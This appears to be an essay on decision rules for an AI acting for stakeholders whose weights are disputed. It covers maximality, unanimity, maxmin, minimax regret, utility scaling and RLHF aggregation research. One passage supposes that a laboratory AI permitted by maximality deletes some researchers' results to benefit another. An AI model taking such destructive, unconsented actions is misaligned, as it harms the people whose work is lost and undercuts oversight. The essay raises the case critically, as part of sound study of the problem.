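Mogensen uses maximality to argue that people who want to do the most good know much less than they think about how to do it. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children at about $7,500 each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation can achieve an outcome as good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. If only the direct effects counted, donating to the Against Malaria Foundation would clearly do more good.

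The indirect effects are much harder to judge. Saving children's lives may increase the population, but parents whose children survive tend to have fewer of them, and studies differ on which effect is larger. A larger population might further strain natural resources or produce more inventions, and the additional lives may be good in themselves. Any of these changes could slightly alter the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, raising the chance of extinction by one in ten quadrillion would cancel the benefit of saving one life.

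Mogensen, building on work by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, argues that we can't assume the unknown effects cancel out, because there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A precise best-guess probability would overstate how much we know. He therefore represents a reasonable person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, and argues that the set is wide enough to include at least one that ranks Make-A-Wish above the nets. Under maximality, someone who cares only about doing the most good may then give to either charity.

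He expects the same result for other leading health charities. Projects aimed directly at the distant future face the same problem, because there is even less evidence that they work. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that the problem is deeper still, because nobody has even thought of many of the futures that matter.

The weakest step is the claim that the set is so wide. Mogensen says he can't prove it, because there is no accepted theory of how wide a set the evidence requires. He relies on intuition and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree.

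The conclusion could also change if the donor had more than two options. A distribution that favours Make-A-Wish because nets increase the population would presumably favour a family-planning charity even more. If every distribution ranked some other charity above Make-A-Wish, even if the charity differed from one distribution to another, E-admissibility would forbid giving to Make-A-Wish, just as it forbids R. Maximality would still permit the gift unless the same charity were better under every distribution. Mogensen is not sure that suitable charities exist, since many sensible-looking projects have had no effect or made things worse.

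Mogensen is inclined to believe that the nets are the better choice. He claims only that he can't rule out maximality and knows of no theory that supports the usual ranking without understating our ignorance. A reader who is certain that the nets are better could take that as a reason to reject maximality or such wide sets of distributions.

DiGiovanni thinks the goal is at fault when maximality gives no firm answer. Maximality does give firm answers for everyday aims. For example, no plausible distribution makes wandering blindly into the road safer than using the pavement. It stops giving them when someone tries to promote the welfare of everyone, everywhere, for all time. Someone with that aim may still give to the malaria charity for other reasons, such as a duty to help people in desperate need.

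### A single dissenting evaluation

Critics discussed the rule during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good. Magnus Vinding shared second prize for an essay that, according to the judges' comments in Aldred and Tremlett, objects that maximality is too sensitive to outliers and small updates.

An example from the laboratory supports both complaints. Under a schedule called W, A loses 67 points and B and C gain 100 each. Its weighted value is 100 minus 167 times A's weight. A's weight cannot exceed 0.6, so W is worse than the queue only if A's weight is between about 0.599 and 0.6, and even then by at most 0.2. At A's lowest weight, W is better by 66.6. If W and the queue are the only options, maximality permits both and gives the agent no reason to favour W. If A lost 66 points instead of 67, W would beat the queue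 under every weighting and the agent would have to run it. But if A's loss rose from 67 to 200, maximality would still permit both.

Vinding proposes that preference come in degrees. His formula takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, subtracts one midpoint from the other, and divides by half the combined width of the two ranges. W's expected value ranges from −0.2 to 66.6, so its midpoint is 33.2 and half its width is 33.4. The queue's expected value is always zero. The result is 33.2 divided by 33.4, or about 0.99, where 1 is a full preference for W.

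Clifton objects that a benefit unaffected by the choice can change this formula's ranking. Suppose one schedule is worth 4, 0 and 0 under three evaluations, and a second is worth 1 under all three. The midpoints are 2 and 1, so the formula ranks the first schedule higher. Now suppose the laboratory will also receive a benefit worth 0, 4 and 0, whichever schedule runs. The totals become 4, 4 and 0 for the first schedule and 1, 5 and 1 for the second. The midpoints are now 2 and 3, so the second schedule ranks higher. Taking the midpoint of the differences between the schedules avoids this problem, but Clifton points out that it can rank options in a circle. This method ranks an option worth (3, 3, 0) above one worth (1, 4, 1), that option above one worth (2, 2, 2), and (2, 2, 2) above (3, 3, 0).

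Mogensen, another judge, replies that maximality answers the yes-or-no question of whether someone should prefer one option to another, and that it is unclear what a partial answer would mean. This explains why the rule has a sharp cutoff, but it doesn't help an agent just short of the cutoff choose between W and the queue. Aldred and Tremlett report that the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. But the third judge, DiGiovanni, wrote the argument that the competition invited people to attack, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence that the objections fail.

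Maximality also takes no account of how plausible each evaluation is. Two options are incomparable if one admissible evaluation favours the first and another favours the second, even if hardly anyone would defend either evaluation. The obvious remedy is to average the evaluations, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. DiGiovanni replies that people use a set of distributions because they cannot say which one is best, and that the weights would usually be as hard to justify as a single probability.

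Equal weights are no safer, because the answer depends on how we describe the problem. Suppose a plan works only if two independent steps both succeed, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The plan's chance of success is then between 0.04 and 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. If we instead take the midpoint for each step, 0.5, and multiply, we get 0.25. If the plan is worth trying only when its chance of success is above 0.3, it is worth trying by the first method but not by the second.

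This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the averaging is easy. But DiGiovanni accepts that the edges of a set of beliefs are vague and that any exact boundary is partly arbitrary. If the researchers had set the floor at 0.201 instead of 0.2, A's weight could not have exceeded 0.598, and the agent would have had to run W.

Maximality is easier to defend when evaluations disagree about weights than when they disagree about probabilities. An extreme probability may simply be a bad forecast, but the group has agreed to allow a weight of 0.6 for A, and the evaluation that ranks W below the queue reflects the interests of someone who would lose 67 points. That is a reason to let the agent keep the queue, although it doesn't show that W and the queue are equally good.

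### Permission for an AI with wide powers

Maximality gives an agent more freedom when people know less or agree on less, because adding an evaluation to the admissible set can permit new options but never forbid ones already permitted. Under the unanimity rule, adding an evaluation can only remove options, because an action has to pass every one.

If the agent can only reorder a queue, the extra freedom does limited harm. The worst it may do with the original three schedules is to run Z, which leaves A 6 points worse off. But if it also controls the laboratory's storage, it could delete B's and C's results to make room for A's. A would gain 1,000 points, and B and C would lose 900 each. With equal weights, the deletion is worth about −267. When A has the largest admissible weight, the deletion is worth 240, far more than any of the three schedules, so maximality and E-admissibility both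 permit it. The unanimity rule forbids it because it is worth −520 when B or C has the most weight.

The agent would have followed its rule, but B and C could not have predicted from that rule whether it would delete their results or run X. That would depend on how the agent chooses among permitted options, which might come from a habit it acquired in training or a preference of the company that built it. Unlike maximality, Bewley's inertia would at least require the agent to keep to the default in such cases.

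DiGiovanni's "other reasons" could exclude the deletion. For example, a ban on destroying people's work without their consent would exclude it whatever the weighted sums were. This fits Bradley's view that maximality only removes bad options and that something else has to choose among the rest. But then the ban, rather than maximality, would protect B and C, and its designer would have to foresee each kind of harm that maximality permits.

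How much maximality forbids also depends on the task. For an agent that only has to finish the night's jobs, many schedules will be worse than a particular alternative under every evaluation, and maximality will exclude them. If designers told a powerful AI to promote the good of everyone, now and in the future, Mogensen's argument would apply to nearly everything it could do, and maximality would forbid almost nothing.

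## The case for one weighting, or for the worst case

Under maximality, the laboratory's agent must still choose among X, Y and Z by some other criterion. An agent that maximises a single weighted sum, or guards against the worst case, never has to defer because its rule always selects an option.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for a single weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises: each person ranks lotteries by expected utility; the group's ranking, on which a planner or an AI would act, also follows expected utility, so it leaves no pair of options unranked; and the group adopts any ranking that everyone shares, which is the ordinary Pareto principle. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights. The same form appears in Kurata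 and Nakamura's theorem.

If two lotteries give each researcher the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the expected utilities of A, B and C. A coin toss between X and Z gives them expected gains of 0, 5.5 and 2, halfway between their gains from X and from Z. Because the group follows expected utility, its value for the toss must also be halfway between its values for X and Z. The same averaging holds for any two options at any odds, so the group's value must be a weighted sum of the three expected utilities plus a constant. The third premise rules out negative weights.

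The theorem doesn't fix the weights, which can be unequal, or zero for some people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs, which is a separate difficulty.

Critics have also attacked the second premise. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group need not follow expected utility even if its members do, and Mudekereza (2025) cites this view with approval in *Robust Social Planning*. Suppose an agent can give one free machine to A or to B, who would gain equally from it. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether the agent gives the machine to A or tosses a coin for it, but many people think the toss is fairer. Defenders of the unanimity rule reject a different part of the premise, the requirement that the group rank every pair of options, without which Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to an AI.

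### Averaging over the weightings

Someone who is unsure of the weights can still use a single weighting, the average of the possible ones. An action's value is linear in the weights, so its expected value over the possible weightings equals its value at their average. If the three corners are equally likely, the average weights the stakeholders equally.

Averaging rules out fewer good actions than the unanimity rule does. The average weighting is itself admissible, so any action that beats the default under every admissible weighting also beats it under the average. When there is only one alternative to the default, an averaging agent therefore takes every action that the unanimity rule permits, and some others. One of these is schedule W, under which A loses 67 points and B and C gain 100 each. W is worth about 44.3 with equal weights, but the unanimity rule forbids it because it falls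 0.2 short of the default at a single corner of the set of weightings.

The average can also hide a serious loss to one stakeholder. Suppose that if the agent deleted A's results, A would lose 1,000 points and B and C would gain 600 each. With equal weights, the deletion is worth about 67 points, so an agent that follows the average would go ahead. The unanimity rule forbids the deletion because it is worth −360 at A's corner.

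Whether averaging makes sense depends on why there are several weightings. If one is correct and nobody knows which, the agent can treat the weights like any other unknown quantity, although it still needs a probability for each. But if the researchers have not agreed on the weights, there is no fact to estimate, and an agent that takes the average settles their dispute for them.

Even someone who accepts the weighted sum as an ideal might not want an AI to compute it from the preferences people report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, so a simple average favours it. But the users have said what they would enjoy, not what would be right overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto in such a case.

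### A hundred dollars for Alice or Bob

The unanimity rule may not settle what an AI should do even when acting is better than not acting under every admissible weighting. Suppose that an AI finds $100 and can give it to Alice or to Bob. Either gift is better than leaving the money there under every weighting that gives both of them some weight. The rule therefore permits both gifts, and choosing between them requires judging how much Alice's gain counts against Bob's, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

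The AI could split the money, but a split implies a weighting too. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the dollars they receive. An even split is then best if the weights are equal, while $80 for Alice and $20 for Bob is best only if her weight is twice his. Tossing a coin for the whole sum favours neither of them but gives each an expected utility of 5, compared with about 7.1 from an even split.

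A defender of the rule can reply that Alice and Bob could make this choice themselves, by bargaining or agreeing in advance on equal shares. A bad choice also does limited harm, since neither of them ends up with less than they had. An AI that applied a mistaken weighting to every decision could take away what they already own.

This guarantee is less reassuring the more the AI adds. If Alice and Bob have $100 each and the AI produces another $10,000, it could give all of the new money to Alice, because the rule protects only the original $200. For an AI that produced most of a society's wealth, the choice among improvements would matter far more than the guarantee. The objection shows that the unanimity test needs a second rule, like the second stage in Ortoleva's theory, to choose among the actions that pass, but it doesn't show that the AI should take actions that fail.

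### Guarding against the worst case

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case approach its standard form, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The decision maker has a set P of probability distributions and ranks each option f by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = min over p in P of Eₚ[u(f)].

Unlike standard theory, judging each option by its lowest value across the admissible weightings allows a person to value hedging. The lowest values of Y and Z are 1.8 and −1.2, but a coin toss between them is worth at least 2.1 under every admissible weighting.

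In the laboratory, maxmin chooses X. If the researchers allowed every possible weighting, maxmin would choose the option that gives the most to whoever gains least, which is again X.

When the values are gains over the default, under maxmin the AI runs a schedule only if the schedule's lowest gain is positive, so any schedule it runs also passes the unanimity test. Maxmin could therefore serve as a second rule for Alice and Bob's problem, alongside the unanimity rule.

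Maxmin can conflict with the unanimity rule when the agent compares total values. Suppose the queue is worth 10 under one evaluation and 20 under another, while a new schedule is worth 12 and 13. Maxmin chooses the new schedule because its minimum is higher, even though it is worse by 7 under the second evaluation. The unanimity rule keeps the queue because the two evaluations disagree about which option is better.

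Maxmin also leaves out how much better the agent could have done. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, accounts for this. An option's regret under a weighting is the amount by which it falls short of the best available option under that weighting. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret across the weightings is smallest.

| Option | Value at equal weights | Lowest value | Regret at A's corner | Regret at B's corner | Regret at C's corner | Largest regret |
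|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Y | 3.67 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Z | 2 | −1.2 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Existing queue | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

Equal weights and minimax regret choose Y, while maxmin chooses X. (Checking the corners is enough for regret too, because an option's regret at an average of the corners is never more than the same average of its corner regrets.) If Z were the only alternative to the queue, equal weights would favour Z by 2. Minimax regret would also favour Z, because Z falls short of the queue by at most 1.2, while the queue can fall short of Z by up to 4.8. The unanimity rule and maxmin on gains would keep the queue.

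Minimax regret shares a weakness with Levi's rule. Adding an option that the agent rejects can still change its choice. Suppose someone proposes a schedule T that takes 10 points each from A and B and gives C 15. T is worth 5 at C's corner and −5 at the other two. Its largest regret is 10.4, so the agent rejects it. But adding T raises the regret at C's corner to 3.2 for Y and 2.8 for X, so the agent switches from Y to X. Anyone who can add proposals to the list could exploit this.

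Worst-case reasoning can also let one person's beliefs decide. Mudekereza considers a planner who adds up people's utilities but worries that all their models of the world may be wrong. Under a Pareto principle limited to choices where everyone's tastes agree, the planner adopts one person's beliefs, never a mixture of several people's, and so behaves, in Mudekereza's term, as a dictator.

### Every complete ranking sets a degree of caution

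A single weighting and a worst-case rule look like opposites, but they have the same mathematical form. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, start with a set of probability distributions and the ranking on which all of them agree. They then consider ways to complete that ranking without reversing any of it. If the completed ranking is transitive and meets a mild continuity condition, their Proposition 2 shows that it must rank options by

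V(f) = α(f) × (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α(f)) × (highest expected utility of f),

where α(f) is a number from 0 to 1. They call it the degree of caution, and it can differ from one option to another. Maxmin sets it to 1 for every option.

A similar argument works for weightings. A schedule that gives every researcher the same gain is worth that gain under any weighting. Y is worth between 1.8 and 5.4, so any completion must rank it at least as high as a gain of 1.8 for everyone and no higher than one of 5.4. By continuity, some equal gain in between is exactly as good as Y. With equal weights, that gain is 3.67, so the degree of caution is (5.4 − 3.67) ÷ (5.4 − 1.8), or about 0.48.

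| Option | Range of values | Caution under equal weights | Caution under maxmin | Caution under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.2 to 4.2 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Y | 1.8 to 5.4 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Z | −1.2 to 4.8 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |

The minimax regret figures hold only for the original list of schedules. Adding T raises the caution applied to Y from 0.28 to about 0.89, so the agent abandons Y.

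A designer could instead apply the same degree of caution to every option, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. The agent would then run Y at any setting below 0.75 and X at any setting above it. This makes the dispute between X and Y clearer because the researchers can argue about one number, although the theorem doesn't determine what that number should be.

Some choices of α are unreasonable. If the agent applied full caution to X and none to a version of X that gave everyone 0.1 less, it would value X at 2.2 and the worse version at 4.1. Danan and colleagues point out that the converse of their result fails because some ways of assigning caution, like this one, reverse comparisons on which every distribution agrees.

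The proposition applies only to rankings that compare everything. It doesn't show that an AI must have such a ranking, and an agent that keeps the default whenever evaluations disagree has not chosen any α. But advocates of equal weights haven't avoided the question of how cautious to be, since equal weights set a degree of caution separately for each schedule.

### Training on averages and on the worst-off

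Developers face a version of this choice when they train a language model on feedback from people who disagree. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on annotators' comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons resembles using a single weighting, but a comparison shows which answer a person prefers without directly showing by how much. If 60% of users prefer one answer by 0.1 units of utility and 40% prefer the other by 1, the first can win most of the comparisons even though the second has the higher average utility.

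*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this problem by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In the paper's model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))). A higher β makes choices less random, so they reveal less about how strong a preference is.

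With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1), which is about 2.07 when β is 4. Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons, reaches this limit. When β is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that limit. If training must keep the model close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

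In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner". They analyse a version that limits the size of rewards. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies another gap between RLHF and maximising total welfare. RLHF can settle at a point where slightly more weight on A's data would raise welfare and slightly more on B's would lower it, if the effects cancel out on average. A designer maximising welfare would shift weight towards A's data.

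Researchers have also trained models to serve the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, learns a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model on whichever group has the lowest reward. *MPO* (2025) points out that the extra reward models take a lot of compute and that competing objectives make training unstable.

The method also depends on knowing what the worst-off group wants, which is difficult if the group is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF in *SharedRep-RLHF* on film reviews, with a simulated majority that wanted short text and a minority that mainly wanted positive text. When the minority supplied 20% of the data, MaxMin-RLHF achieved a minority score of 0.673. At 1%, the score fell to 0.590, compared with 0.808 for a model trained on the true rewards. Their own method, which learns shared preferences from everyone's data, scored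 0.725 at 20% and 0.687 at 1%. In a second test, on mathematics problems, their method did better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority was 10% or less but did worse at 15% and 20%.

Aiming at the worst-off group doesn't always help that group. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained three small language models to match different countries' answers to opinion surveys. They compared training on the average reward, on the lowest country's reward, and on an adaptive mix that gives more weight to countries with low past scores. Each cell below gives the average score across countries, then the lowest country's score. The scores measure agreement with another model's estimates of each country's opinions.

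| Task and model | Average reward | Lowest reward | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict answer shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Predict answer shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Predict answer shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Rank answers, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
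| Rank answers, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Rank answers, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

Training on the lowest reward improved the lowest country score in four of the six rows, compared with training on the average. For Llama's rankings, it raised that score by 0.014 but reduced the average by 0.075. The adaptive method did best in every row, although with Qwen on a survey of American demographic groups, training on the lowest reward produced a higher average (0.823 against 0.780). Gemma's lowest country score for ranking was 0.434 before any of this training, and training on either the average or the lowest reward reduced it.

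*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tests more directly whether everyone gains. It uses 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. It divides people into six overlapping groups, one of which includes everyone, and compares each group's welfare with what the best single policy for that group could achieve. For the worst-served group, the best achievable welfare averaged 1.28 times actual welfare under Nash learning with one policy for everyone, and 1.12 times when people received a coffee at random. Nash learning raised average welfare above the random choice but lowered it for several groups. An agent that required every group to gain would therefore have kept serving coffee at random.

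Brodkey and colleagues' own method uses people's group memberships to decide which coffee to serve them. It reduced the ratio to 1.08 and did better than random choice in all six groups. Personalising the coffee avoids much of the conflict between average welfare and the worst-off group, but the laboratory's agent can't personalise a queue that all three researchers share.

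## Which weightings count and who sets them

Before the agent in the laboratory compared any schedules, someone chose the unit in which the table measures each researcher's gains and set a minimum of 0.2 for each weight. Changing either choice can reverse a verdict of the unanimity rule.

### Putting utilities on one scale

Suppose C states the same preferences in numbers five times as large, so that Y lowers C's score by 5 points instead of 1. C's situation hasn't changed, but when C has the largest admissible weight, Y's weighted total is now 0.2 × 12 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.6, so Y fails. Reducing C's weight to match would cancel the change, but the floor on the weights stays the same whatever units C uses. A minimum weight therefore has no definite meaning until the researchers agree on a common scale.

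Preferences alone don't provide a common scale for comparing people's interests. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper, points out that we can't determine from utility functions whether Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka. The paper compares several ways to build a scale from the spread of each person's utilities.

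Range scaling, also called the zero-one rule, makes the distance between the best and worst options the same for everyone. In the laboratory, A's gains run from −6 to 8, B's from 0 to 9 and C's from −1 to 3, so we divide them by 14, 9 and 4. Z is then worth −0.43 to A, 1 to B and 0.75 to C. Its value at A's corner rises from −1.2 to about 0.09, so the unanimity rule now permits Z.

Sen objected in 1970 that range scaling only looks fair, because other methods are just as symmetrical. For example, we could set everyone's worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. In response, the normalization paper argues that a good method should give everyone an equal say, and it tentatively prefers variance scaling for that reason. Variance scaling gives each person's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean.

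The two methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose only A and B use the queue one night, and their jobs can run in eighteen orders. A cares only whether one job finishes by morning, which is worth 10 to A and happens in nine of the orders. For B, one order is worth 10, one is worth 0, and the other sixteen are worth 5. The existing queue is B's best order, but it leaves A's job unfinished. The agent could switch to an order that finishes A's job and is worth 5 to B.

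Range scaling divides both researchers' utilities by 10. Variance scaling divides each researcher's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is 5 for A and 5/3 for B.

| Scaling | A's gain | B's gain | Value at (0.6, 0.4) | Value at equal weights | Value at (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 2 | −3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

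If each weight must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the switch beats the existing queue under every admissible weighting after range scaling, but under none of them after variance scaling.

The paper's case against range scaling uses the example of Sophie, who is uncertain between two moral theories. She gives a 1% chance to a theory that forbids all lying, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range scaling makes a lie as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second, so on range scaling Sophie should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. The fault is that range scaling uses only the extremes, which favours anyone who, like A, sorts the options into two groups. The example is less troubling for people than for theories, though, because A may really care as much about the one job as B does about the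 difference between best and worst.

Both methods also depend on which options are on the list. If someone adds a schedule under which A loses 100 points, A's range grows from 14 to 108 and A's scaled loss under Z shrinks from 0.43 to 0.06, even if nobody would run the new schedule. If the list contains only one action and the default, everyone who isn't indifferent has a scaled gain or loss of the same size, and equal weights amount to a majority vote. The paper therefore recommends scaling over all the decisions a person might face. This lets some decisions matter more to them than others, but it requires knowing roughly where tonight's schedules fall among everything that could happen to A. The laboratory could use a year of past queues as a substitute for that full set.

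### A formula for the minimum weight

Once the gains share a scale, a short formula gives an action's worst value. Suppose each of n stakeholders must receive at least (1 − e)/n of the weight, where e is a number from 0 to 1. The floors use up 1 − e of the total and leave e to distribute. Stakeholder i's weight is then

wᵢ = (1 − e)/n + e × qᵢ,

where the qᵢ are non-negative shares of the spare weight and sum to one. If gᵢ is the stakeholder's gain, the action's value is

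Σ wᵢgᵢ = (1 − e) × (mean gain) + e × Σ qᵢgᵢ.

The last sum is an average of the gains, so it can't be lower than the smallest one. It equals the smallest gain when all the spare weight goes to the person who does worst. Therefore

worst value = (1 − e) × (mean gain) + e × (smallest gain).

The laboratory's floor of 0.2 corresponds to an e of 0.4. For Y, the formula gives 0.6 × 11/3 + 0.4 × (−1) = 1.8, which matches the corner check. The table uses the original gains.

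| Option | Mean gain | Smallest gain | Worst value, e = 0 | Worst value, e = 0.4 | Worst value, e = 1 | Passes when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 1 | always |
| Y | 3.67 | −1 | 3.67 | 1.8 | −1 | e is below 0.79 |
| Z | 2 | −6 | 2 | −1.2 | −6 | e is below 0.25 |

All three schedules pass with equal weights (e = 0), but only X passes if the researchers allow every weighting (e = 1). An action with a positive mean gain m and a largest individual loss L passes if e is less than m/(m + L). At e = 0.4, it passes only if nobody loses as much as 1.5 times the mean gain. If the probabilities are uncertain too, the agent applies the formula to each distribution in the belief set and takes the lowest result.

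Using equal weights requires an exact exchange rate between the researchers' gains, while allowing every weighting requires none. Sen's partial comparability explains why someone might choose a set in between. With the floor of 0.2, no researcher's weight can be more than three times another's, so choosing that floor means judging that a point for C matters at least a third as much as a point for A, and at most three times as much. Sen describes such a model as "precisely articulating the exact extent of inexactness" in our comparisons.

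### Drawing the boundary

An exact boundary can be arbitrary, as Schedule W shows. Under that schedule, A loses 67 points and B and C gain 100 each. It passes when e is below about 0.398 but fails the laboratory's test at 0.4.

A designer can use several sets of weightings and match them to the stakes. The set for a smaller value of e lies inside the set for a larger one, so an action that passes at one value also passes at every smaller value. The laboratory might require agreement at e = 0.2 for changes that the agent can undo, and at e = 0.8 for permanent ones. W and Z would then pass as reversible changes, and Y would fail if it were permanent. Deleting A's results would give B and C 600 points each and take 1,000 from A. It passes only when e is below about 0.06, so it would fail at either level.

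This doesn't remove the arbitrariness, since someone still has to choose the levels and decide which actions count as permanent. But the agent can report the value of e at which each action fails, so the head of the laboratory can see that W failed by 0.002 and the deletion by a wide margin.

### One person against everyone else

The minimum weight has a worse problem in large groups. In Sen's example of Nero and the burning of Rome, suppose that a million Romans each lose 1 point from the fire, Nero gains 1,000, and an AI could put the fire out. With e at 0.4, each person's minimum weight shrinks as the population grows, but the spare 0.4 of the weight can still all go to Nero. Putting out the fire has a mean gain of about 1, but Nero loses 1,000, so the result is negative when he gets the spare weight. The AI must therefore defer, and the rule no longer gives the one verdict that Sen thought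 obvious.

Even people an action doesn't affect can change the result. If the laboratory adds fourteen colleagues who gain and lose nothing, Y's mean gain falls from 3.67 to 0.65, and Y fails because C still loses 1. Limiting the ratio between weights avoids both problems. If nobody's weight may be more than three times anyone else's, X, Y and Z get the same verdicts as before, adding the fourteen colleagues doesn't change Y's verdict, and Nero can't block the fire brigade.

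Another remedy is to require a supermajority of evaluations to support an action, rather than all of them. The outcome depends on what the designer counts. If the laboratory's agent needed only two of the three corner weightings, it could delete A's results for the benefit of B and C, because the deletion is worth 280 at each of their corners. A supermajority of this kind ignores how much the outvoted person loses.

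Excluding the extreme weightings works better here. If nobody's weight may exceed 0.4, Z's worst value rises to 0.6 and W's to 33.2, so both pass. The deletion still fails, with a worst value of −40. However, A must now accept Z, which the original rule would have prevented.

### The record of vetoes

The best-known political test of unanimity is the liberum veto of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, which lasted from the mid-seventeenth century until 1791. A single deputy could end a session of parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything it had passed. Between 1573 and 1763, 53 of about 150 sessions produced no laws, 32 of them because of the veto. Russia, Prussia and other powers bribed deputies to block reforms, and Poland's neighbours divided up the country between 1772 and 1795.

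The laboratory's rule is milder in two ways. C's objection to Y leaves X available, whereas a Polish deputy's objection voided the whole session's work. The deputy also didn't have to show that anyone would be harmed, so a foreign government had to bribe only one deputy. An AI that acts on unverified claims of loss would have the same weakness.

The veto had defenders, including the American politician John Calhoun. *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* recounts how he used Poland to argue that government by broad consent could work even in an extreme form. Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, credits the republic's institutions with protecting the nobility's freedom, making room for religious diversity and restraining the king. Those benefits went mainly to nobles, who were the only people with a vote. Poland also had strong neighbours and an elected king with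 few powers, so we can't tell from its collapse how much harm the veto did by itself.

A narrower veto may be easier to justify. Li, Roland and Xie's *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* models violent contests for control of a government that can persecute its opponents. It shows that when a society has little cohesion, only an individual veto against persecution removes the risk of such contests. That supports a veto over acts like deleting someone's results, but not over every change to a queue.

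The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of these trade-offs in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm that group decisions do to those who oppose them, but increases the time and effort needed to reach a decision. A rational person would choose the rule that minimises the expected sum of the two. According to the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, that rule would be unanimity if decisions took no time or effort to reach.

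Unanimity is hard to reach because everyone's consent is needed. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains that people will hide their preferences and hold out for a larger share of the gains. When a rule requires less than unanimity, the group can seek someone else's consent in place of a stubborn member's, so bargaining becomes much easier. The chapter cites towns where an exception to the zoning rules fails if 20% of nearby property owners object. Getting the consent of the other 80% is much easier than getting everyone's.

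Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, tested the theory on 17 groups of five people. In each of nine rounds, a group first chose how many votes a decision would need. One member then proposed points on a grid. Each person started with $30 and lost more money the farther the group's point was from their own ideal point, and the group paid a fee for each vote the proposer collected. No group ever chose to require all five votes. On average, participants voted to require 2.18 votes when the fee was high and the distance penalty low, and 3.66 when the fee was low and the penalty high.

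The direction of this result supports matching the required level of agreement to the stakes. It is weaker evidence against unanimity for an AI, which can check every corner weighting with almost no effort. In the experiment, a group that failed to agree earned nothing, whereas the laboratory would still have its existing queue. Participants could also see one another's ideal points, so the experiment did not test how people behave when they can hide what they want.

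The cost account doesn't fix an exact threshold either. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) argues that when Buchanan and Tullock's model allows several optimal majorities, the choice among them needs a justification other than optimality. A designer who replaces unanimity with an 80% supermajority may therefore have to defend that figure as they would a floor of 0.2.

### Overstated losses

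C loses 1 point under Y but gains 1 under X. If C claims to lose 4 under Y, Y's value at C's corner falls to zero, so Y fails and the agent runs X, leaving C 2 points better off than if it had told the truth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this kind of incentive as one obstacle to having an AI maximise people's combined preferences.

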